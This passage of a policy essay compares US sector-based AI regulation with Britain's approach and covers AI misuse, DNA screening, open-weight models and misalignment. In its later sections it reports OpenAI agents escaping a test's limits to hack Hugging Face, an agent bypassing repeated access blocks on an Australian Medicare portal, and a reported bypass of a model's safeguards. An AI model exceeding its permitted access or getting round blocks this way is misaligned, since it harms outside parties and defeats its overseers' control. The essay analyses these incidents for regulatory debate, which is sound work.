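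The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to win refunds for consumers. In 2026 it opened an inquiry into AI developers' safety incidents, but the most ambitious cases have come from the states, many of which can seek penalties for a first violation.

Kentucky brought the first state case against an AI chatbot, Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, 2026). The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Later that month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition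 of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

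OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and every incident in the complaints may predate it, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

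Iowa's petition cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it, as Opsahl reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). Under sector regulation, the maker of a medical device that gave that advice would have had 30 days to report the death to the FDA, which could have asked how the maker had tested the product. OpenAI had no such reporting duty, so the public learned of the death from the parents.

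A court has to decide whether OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly. It does not have to decide, as the FDA would, how often a chatbot may be wrong about drug interactions or which tests would measure that. The suits also come after the harm. Including Florida's, they put many of the same claims before nine different state courts, which may disagree.

They could still change the whole industry. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. It also agreed to stronger safety measures for children and soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, according to Fortune. If OpenAI accepts comparable terms, it may also urge its competitors to follow.

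In *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the privacy group EPIC sees Florida's suit as proof that "no law has an AI exemption". Google said much the same in 2023, and the suits support that point. They offer little support for Google's claim that experienced sector regulators handle AI best, because the people handling ChatGPT's medical mistakes are prosecutors and judges with no special knowledge of medicine.

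### One fault in ten sectors

Sector regulators may also miss a fault that many products share. In a hypothetical example, companies in ten sectors build products on the same language model, which occasionally drops the word "not" when it summarizes a long document. A hospital's software turns "do not give penicillin" into "give penicillin". An insurer's software tells a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it does not. Each of the ten regulators opens an investigation after 100 reports, but each receives only 30 over a year. None of them investigates, although together they have 300 reports.

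At that pace, each regulator would need three years and four months to receive 100 reports, while a body that saw all the reports would need four months.

A single death can be enough to start an investigation, and regulators do not wait for a fixed number of reports. But an agency can easily mistake 30 scattered reports for user error, especially if it has no reason to suspect the AI model. The health regulator would probably look for the fault in the hospital's software, and the insurance regulator would probably look in the insurer's software.

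The hub could catch the fault if it had two kinds of information. It would need incident reports from every sector in a common form, with at least the product, the date, what the system did and what harm followed. It would also need to know which model and version each product uses. Otherwise it would see only 300 complaints about dozens of products from unrelated companies. It would also help to know roughly how widely people use each model, because a popular model will attract more reports than an obscure one even if it is more reliable.

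The federal government does not appear to have any such system. The FDA, NHTSA and the CFPB collect reports or complaints separately and in different forms. NTIA's proposal for national registries of AI incidents and high-risk deployments would have filled part of this gap. Private databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, which rarely cover errors such as a wrong word in a hospital summary.

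Even within one sector, regulators may not know which model a product uses. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* encourages makers to say in their public summaries whether a device uses a large language model, so that a later version of the list can identify such devices. That would help, but a hospital regulator trying to trace the missing "not" would also need the model's name and version.

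Computer security offers a precedent. A program funded by the US government assigns shared identifiers to publicly known software flaws, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as their severity and the products they affect. A hospital and a bank can use these records to discover that they have the same flaw. AI faults would be harder to catalog, because they may appear in only a few answers out of a thousand, and a deployer may have trained the model further on its own data. NIST also could not require companies to report them. Sector regulators could require reports in their own fields, but general-purpose chatbots may not have a sector regulator.

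### The shortage of specialists

All of this takes people who understand AI, and the agencies have been losing them. The FDA's main unit for AI scientists had grown to about 40 people by early 2025. Its staff tried to break the AI models in new devices and checked whether performance declined over time. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of them then left or lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cost cutting. The FDA's center for digital health policy lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled, and one former reviewer warned that things were more likely to slip through.

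The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, replied that the FDA holds AI to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting specialists. Nobody has shown that the cuts led the FDA to authorize an unsafe device. But the FDA now has fewer staff to check AI devices, and the list of those devices has kept growing.

The other agencies have had cuts too. NHTSA lost members of its small office for automated vehicles in early 2025. That April the administration sent dismissal notices to roughly 1,500 of the CFPB's 1,700 employees, though courts delayed the dismissals. Congress later cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. Google had asked agencies to publish regular reports on their capacity gaps, which would have made such losses public. In the FDA's case, the details came from employees who talked to journalists.

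Opponents of a new AI agency can reply that it would have to compete with existing regulators for the same scarce experts. The FDA often had to persuade computer scientists to turn down higher pay in the private sector. A new agency might well take its first recruits from the FDA and NHTSA.

The reply leaves open where these people should work. Ten agencies with four specialists each may all lack someone who knows how to test a language model, while one agency with 40 could employ several. But a former FDA employee told Reuters that the agency's AI scientists worked closely with senior regulators, some of whom had no idea how the technology worked, and explained why a device was or was not safe. That would be harder for specialists in a separate agency. The hub could in theory lend experts to the sector regulators, but CAISI has few to spare.

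## Britain's trial of the same design

Britain chose much the same design seven weeks before Google's white paper appeared. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it out on 29 March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields with support from a central team, and there would be no new AI regulator.

### The white paper of March 2023

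The government gave regulators five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people can challenge a decision and have harm put right. The principles had no legal force of their own. If a British bank used AI to judge mortgage applications, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would use its existing powers to decide what fairness required of the bank.

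The government's reasons were close to Google's. It argued that regulators know the risks in their sectors, and that rigid new laws could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. It also argued that risk depends on use, since a chatbot poses different dangers when it summarizes an article than when it gives medical advice. The government expected to legislate later to make regulators have "due regard" to the principles, but only if monitoring showed this was necessary. By December 2026, no government had introduced an AI bill that would impose this duty.

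In 2022 ministers had proposed only a small coordinating layer, but many respondents wanted more, so the white paper gave the center six jobs. It would evaluate the framework, monitor AI risks across the economy, look for emerging risks and gaps, support trials of new products, inform businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those of other countries. A team with these jobs might notice that the same model was dropping the word "not" in ten different sectors. But the government placed the functions inside a ministry, with no power to instruct a regulator or make a company report a fault. According to JD Supra, the government planned to spend the first year agreeing partnerships with outside organizations to deliver the first functions, and to set up a first version of the center in the longer term.

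### The money and the plans

In February 2024 the government confirmed the design and announced £10 million to train and equip regulators for AI. The money was part of a package of more than £100 million, much of it for research, according to the government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. A dozen regulators sharing the £10 million equally would have received about £830,000 each. That May the House of Commons science committee called the amount "clearly insufficient".

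The government also asked key regulators to publish plans by the end of April 2024. Each regulator was to explain how it was applying the principles, which AI risks it saw in its field, what skills it had and what it would do over the next year. More than a dozen responded.

The FCA concluded that its existing rules on treating customers well and holding senior managers responsible already covered much of the principles. The medicines regulator did find a weakness in the rules, which let makers sell some medical AI products without an independent assessment because the products were in the lowest risk class. It planned to move many of them into higher classes.

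The plans also showed that the regulators were unevenly staffed. Ofcom, which regulates communications, reported about 60 AI specialists. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in every sector, described itself as a small regulator whose budget had not risen since 2016. It could work on only a few AI topics, including recruitment and police use of facial recognition.

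Google had asked for regular reports on such capacity gaps, and the British exercise revealed some gaps. But the regulators assessed themselves, with no common measure of adequate staffing, and uses of AI without a regulator had no one to write a plan for them.

### Uses of AI with no regulator in charge

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, had examined those uses in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). It compared the white paper's principles with the regulators available to apply them, and commissioned lawyers to work through hypothetical cases of people harmed by AI. It found that large parts of the economy had no regulator or were only partly regulated. No regulator comprehensively supervises recruitment and employment, even in regulated industries. Several bodies oversee schools and the police, but their coverage is uneven. There is no direct regulator for much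 of central government's work or for private businesses such as shops.

The lawyers found that people often had legal rights but lacked the information, time or money to use them. The cases were invented, so they cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that dividing oversight of AI among sector regulators depends on every important use belonging to a sector with a regulator.

Three years later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses, reached a similar conclusion. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the law "patchy and confused". The report drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions with researchers, campaigners, companies, regulators and the AI minister. The committee heard of AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, the kind of use the Ada Lovelace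 Institute had warned about.

The committee also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, although the white paper had promised central functions to make it coherent. Ministers had kept the separate regulators, but evidently neither those regulators nor the public could rely on the hub.

The committee's other main finding is that British law applies mainly when someone deploys an AI system, according to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one they consider too dangerous. The committee also objected that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often smaller and less able to find the fault. For example, an employer that buys a biased screening tool may be held liable for the bias even though it cannot inspect the model.

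Most of this evidence is testimony. The committee did not measure how often regulators had failed to deal with a harm, so its report is better evidence of which powers regulators lack than of how much damage those gaps have done.

### A separate institute for frontier models

The white paper treated the models behind chatbots mainly as technology whose risk depends on its use, but within weeks the government was also treating the most capable models as a separate problem. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce with £100 million, ten times what it later gave the regulators. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

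A sector regulator sees a model through the products in its own field, so it has no obvious reason to ask whether the same model could help someone design a pathogen. In its February 2024 response, the government accepted that a context-based approach could miss highly capable general-purpose systems, and argued that their developers might eventually need binding rules. Jones reported that it would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do".

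AISI tests models, researches safeguards and advises ministers. It can examine a closed model before release only if the developer agrees, and it cannot delay a launch or order a developer to disclose an incident. CAISI, its American counterpart, has the same limits and far less money.

Voluntary access has still produced useful results. AISI found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). AISI can also be blunt with the prime minister. In a letter of 29 November 2026, quoted in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), it warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it called this highly uncertain.

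The arrangement is weakest when a developer has something to hide or disagrees. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

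In November, another committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including no compulsory incident reporting, no legal right to test models and no power to stop a deployment. The committee praised AISI but stressed that it is not a regulator. A company that disagrees with AISI about whether a model is safe does not have to act on AISI's view. The committee approved the report four weeks after opening its inquiry, so it had little time to examine how its remedies would work. It is easier to establish which powers are missing, because that is a matter of law.

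### The promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 election, and in that month's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, the new government promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, no AI bill had appeared (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

On 14 September 2026, the human rights committee called for a bill that went well beyond that promise and was much closer to licensing than to the white paper. The bill would create a single AI regulator with power to punish violations, place duties on everyone from developer to deployer, and require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm, including systems able to escape human control.

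Ministers avoided a commitment. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the business committee that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The government's reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, emphasized the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

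In October the government also proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could gain some of the compulsory access that AISI lacks. But the bill is mainly meant to protect essential services from cyberattacks, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has acknowledged that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

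On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed four principles: humans stay in control, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. The experts might work inside the laboratories. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact", according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

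These principles cover several of the business committee's ten gaps, but Burnham asked companies to follow them and did not announce a law requiring it. He indicated that international agreement should come before a British AI bill, and gave no timetable for the bill. He hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to act sooner.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds defended this position a week later, saying that Britain relies on sector-based oversight and on advanced models built in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). If Britain legally required independent testing before release, developers might withhold their best models from the country. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator,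 as Constantin reports. Britain would then give up tests that happen now for a legal right that foreign companies might resist.

Some evidence supports this fear. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about EU rules. But most leading developers kept selling there, sometimes after a delay. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. It does so for medicines, which foreign companies cannot sell in Britain without approval. Such a law would give Britain leverage over a developer that wants British customers, but not over a model it uses only in its own laboratory in California.

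### How far the British case applies to the United States

Reynolds' main argument hardly applies to the United States, where most of the leading closed models come from. An American law would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google where they are based, including models they have not released. If they left the British market, they would lose some customers, but leaving the United States would mean moving staff, data centers and headquarters. Britain's reluctance to legislate alone is therefore weak evidence against an American law on frontier models. An American government might still have a separate worry about slowing its companies down in competition with China.

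The gaps in sector regulation are more relevant, and some of them are probably wider in the United States. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office enforces a general data protection law in nearly every industry. If a shop uses AI to profile its customers, the office can investigate even though shops have no regulator of their own. The United States has no comparable federal law, but it has state attorneys general, who have no close equivalent in Britain. They can sue when federal agencies do nothing, and they have sued over ChatGPT.

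The British plan to start with voluntary principles and legislate if they failed would also be riskier in the United States. A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass its bills, yet Labour, which has had a large majority since 2024, still has not produced the law it promised. An American president would normally need a majority in the House and 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to add powers that the original design left out.

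Regulators' independence affects how well a hub can coordinate them. British ministers could ask the FCA and Ofcom for AI plans but could not dictate the contents. American presidents have more direct control over agencies such as the FDA, and in February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules for White House review as well. A president who wanted sector regulators to follow NIST's advice could therefore push harder than a British minister, but the pressure might not last as long. Britain kept its sector-based approach after the governing party changed in 2024, whereas Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office.

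## Misuse, from fraud to weapons

Sector regulators supervise companies, but the people who misuse AI are often criminals or foreign governments. A banking regulator that can order a bank to fix its mortgage system has no such power over a gang that clones customers' voices. That leaves three places to stop misuse: the developer of the AI system, the supplier of something else the misuser needs, such as a phone line or synthetic DNA, and the victim's defenses. Sector regulators have power over some of these suppliers and many potential victims, but usually not over the developer.

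### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Someone who clones a voice to trick a grandmother out of her savings can go to prison for up to 20 years under federal wire fraud law. Since April 2024, the FTC has also had a rule against posing as a business or government agency, which lets it seek penalties even for a first violation.

Enforcement is the weak part. The FTC brought five cases under the rule in its first year, while Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024. That figure includes scams without AI and leaves out losses that victims never reported. Many of the callers are abroad, where an American agency has little power over them.

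The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, faced an early case in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Within three weeks the FCC ruled that a 1991 law restricting robocalls covers AI-generated voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for faking the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls and vouched for the number without properly checking it, paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in 2025.

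The FCC's rules already required phone companies to verify callers, so Lingo could have flagged the calls before anyone heard them. The FCC, a sector regulator, did not need to know anything about voice cloning to write these preventive rules. But it had no similar power over the company whose software produced the voice.

The FTC once tried to hold a developer responsible for what its customers might do. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews, and barred the company from selling that feature. The commission set the order aside in December 2025, after the White House told it to review past cases that might burden AI innovation.

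Banks can also help stop fraud, because most fraudsters need one to move the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of payment scams, up to £85,000, even if the victims made the payments themselves. That gives the banks a financial reason to stop suspicious transfers. American law generally requires refunds only for payments the customer did not authorize. Congress could extend refunds to scam victims without passing a law about AI.

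NIST can help by improving the tools for labeling and detecting synthetic content. Its 2024 review of these methods might help a bank recognize a cloned voice, but a fraudster can choose software that adds no label.

Sector regulators can therefore prevent some fraud, mainly through phone companies and banks, and courts can punish some of the rest. This partial protection may be acceptable when a bank can refund the victim and fear of prison deters some offenders, but it is much less acceptable for an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country.

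### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is also a crime, but some of the most capable hackers work for governments that will not extradite them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic discovered the campaign and closed the accounts, and no sector regulator was responsible for looking for it.

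Five months later Anthropic had a model that was much better at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

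On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. The company gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations. They were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

No law required Anthropic to do this. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had figured everything out, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had been talking to officials but presented the decision as its own. Either way, the restriction depended on Anthropic's consent, because CAISI could not have stopped a release.

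Private control had its own problems. A small group of unauthorized users got into Mythos on the day of the announcement. Later that month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because it feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government. Anthropic did expand the project in June, Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*.

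### What the financial regulators did

Financial regulators focused on the possible victims. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of several large banks about the model. The meeting produced no rule, written record or public statement, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The essay argues that if hackers later break into one of the banks, investors could accuse its directors of ignoring a warning, and nobody could prove exactly what the warning was.

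In May the Federal Reserve and the OCC postponed some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the OCC also tried Mythos. British financial authorities told firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). New York's financial regulator sent the firms it regulates similar advice, which created no new legal requirements, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

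These steps were sensible and show the value of regulators who already know the banks, but they came only after Anthropic had disclosed what the model could do. If Anthropic had decided to sell Mythos to everyone in April, the OCC could have told banks to hurry but could not have delayed the sale.

New York had already expanded its financial regulator's role beyond the financial sector before sending this advice. Amendments to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act give the regulator power to make and enforce rules on how large frontier developers manage risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

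Much of the software that banks use also has no sector regulator. A bank, a hospital and a power company may all rely on the same free program. Their regulators can tell them to install a fix, but someone has to write it first, and that person may be a volunteer.

Glasswing has run into this problem. It had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Anthropic said in October that it did not have enough people to check everything the model found. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

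The count of 217 understates the project as a whole. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these flaws there are.

### Trade controls

In June the government did stop a model, using export law. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a related model for general use with safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

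The government was reacting to a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

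The legal basis was shaky. The department cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But it had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, and for years it had advised companies that remote use of software was not one, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warned that without broader safety rules, the department might have only private, one-off orders to use.

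The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the two episodes as improvised regulation. An executive order signed in June had set up only a voluntary process for giving the government early access to models.

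In the security section of its 2023 white paper, Google had asked for new trade controls on "specific applications of AI-powered software that are deemed security risks" and on organizations whose support for AI research could threaten global security. The Commerce Department's order was much broader, covering two general-purpose models and every foreign user. Google also wanted governments and companies to share information about security flaws in AI and look for ways to block disinformation campaigns that use faked images or video.

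Google's main answers to dangerous misuse did not depend on its hub-and-spoke model, and it did not explain how the two would work together. Export controls are run by a different part of the Commerce Department from NIST, and bank regulators have no say in them. Companies can share information about flaws without any regulator, as Glasswing's members do.

### Biological weapons and DNA orders

Biological attacks have to be prevented, because punishing them afterward is a poor safeguard. American law already punishes making a biological weapon with up to life in prison. But after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Anthrax does not spread easily from person to person. If an attacker released a disease that does, it could kill millions,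 and no court could compensate for that.

AI developers can monitor how people use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and Google's 2026 proposal would add tests for weapons-related abilities. Outside the AI industry, companies that sell synthetic DNA can also help prevent misuse. Building a virus from scratch requires its genetic material, and laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from these specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If an order looks dangerous, an expert reviews it, and the company can refuse to fill it.

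Screening DNA orders does not require knowing which AI model the customer used, if any, so in this respect it is more robust than any rule for AI developers. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), companies began screening after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and policy has since developed through a series of reactions.

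Screening is still largely voluntary in the United States. Under Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace that policy within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. A funding condition would not stop a private buyer without a federal grant from using a company that does not screen. California has additional requirements for its public universities and their suppliers, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

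In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers would have to screen orders, and that the government would check compliance with audits and test orders. A separate bill would have NIST develop the technical standards. The Senate had taken no further action on the Cotton bill by April, according to AIP's tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

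Together the two bills would apply a design much like Google's to DNA screening. NIST would work out how to screen, and a regulator with legal power would require companies to do it. This could prevent some attacks. Currently, neither NIST nor any sector regulator can require screening across the industry. Federal agencies regulate laboratories that possess certain dangerous pathogens, but someone planning an attack would be unlikely to register with them.

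Compulsory screening would still have gaps. It works best when an order resembles a known threat, but *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, warns that AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. A Microsoft-led team tested this on a computer and reported in *Science* in 2025 that several screening programs missed many redesigned toxins. After the suppliers updated the software, most programs caught far more, though not all. Screening rules would therefore need regular updates, which NIST is well placed to provide. An American law would also not cover a foreign company selling to a foreign buyer.

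### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could shut off Mythos and Fable because they ran on computers it controlled. It could not have done so if it had published their weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, so the developer has no account to close and no record to check. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago a closed model first reached the same general test score. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months.

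The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October the research group Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. With the same lag, counting from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear in October or November. An average lag cannot predict when a particular model will appear, and an unusually large advance may take longer to match. Glasswing's partners should still plan on a head start of only months.

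This weakens sector regulation because a regulator can control only what the companies it regulates do with a model. The OCC could discourage a bank from using Kimi, but a hacker could still use Kimi against the bank.

Licensing, which would require developers to get a public authority's approval before training or releasing a model, has a similar problem. The United States could refuse to let Amazon publish Ergo's weights, but it has no such power over a developer in China, and no regulator can recall weights once they are on thousands of computers. A ban on open-weight models, which Washington debated and decided against in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla, would also have mostly bound people who obey American law.

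A license could still delay the most dangerous abilities, since closed models usually develop them first. The value of a six-month delay depends on how defenders use it. Banks can install fixes and DNA companies can improve their screening in that time, but thousands of the flaws that Glasswing reported were still unfixed after seven months.

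## Whether sector regulation can reach misalignment

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. Misalignment doesn't, because the model itself knowingly acts against what its developer intended, and it may do so before any bank or hospital has bought it. Critics of sector regulation can therefore argue that it comes too late:

1. A sector regulator's power over an AI model begins when someone sells or uses the model in that regulator's sector.
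2. Misalignment arises earlier, while the developer is training the model.
3. A misaligned model can cause serious harm while only its developer is using it.
4. So a sector regulator's power begins too late to prevent some of the serious harm that misalignment can cause.

The FDA can examine a medical device before it goes on sale, and federal banking agencies can examine some companies that perform services for banks. But these powers depend on a product or service meant for the sector. An FDA reviewer can ask how a maker tested the language model in its device, but has no authority over a model that a developer uses only to write its own code.

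The second premise follows largely from Shah and colleagues' definition, which places the cause of misalignment in the model or its training. A bank can itself cause misalignment by training a model further on its own loan files, but a regulator already oversees the bank. The biased mortgage system also counts as misaligned, but it hurts nobody until a bank uses it, so lending regulators can act in time. The argument is about models that can do harm before that point, mainly agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

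The third premise is the most open to dispute. An incident in Australia in June 2026 provides some evidence for it.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance system. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks, according to the AI Incident Database. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the agent as a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training, so no hospital or insurer was using it. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the Australian government learned of the breach from an email on 10 September, 84 days later.

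OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what the agent did. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Both said there was no evidence that it had reached personal records. OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its slow response, the Associated Press reported in The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

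It is unclear whether this was misalignment. It was if the agent recognized the blocks as a refusal and bypassed them, but it was closer to a mistake if the agent thought the files were public, since the site exists to let people download data. Either way, a model harmed an outsider before it was a product. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July also did so during a test.

These incidents support the third premise only for fairly small harms. Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor, but warned that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. That is plausible, since a more capable agent could get into a more important system, but neither incident proves it.

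### Why Australia planned a new regulator

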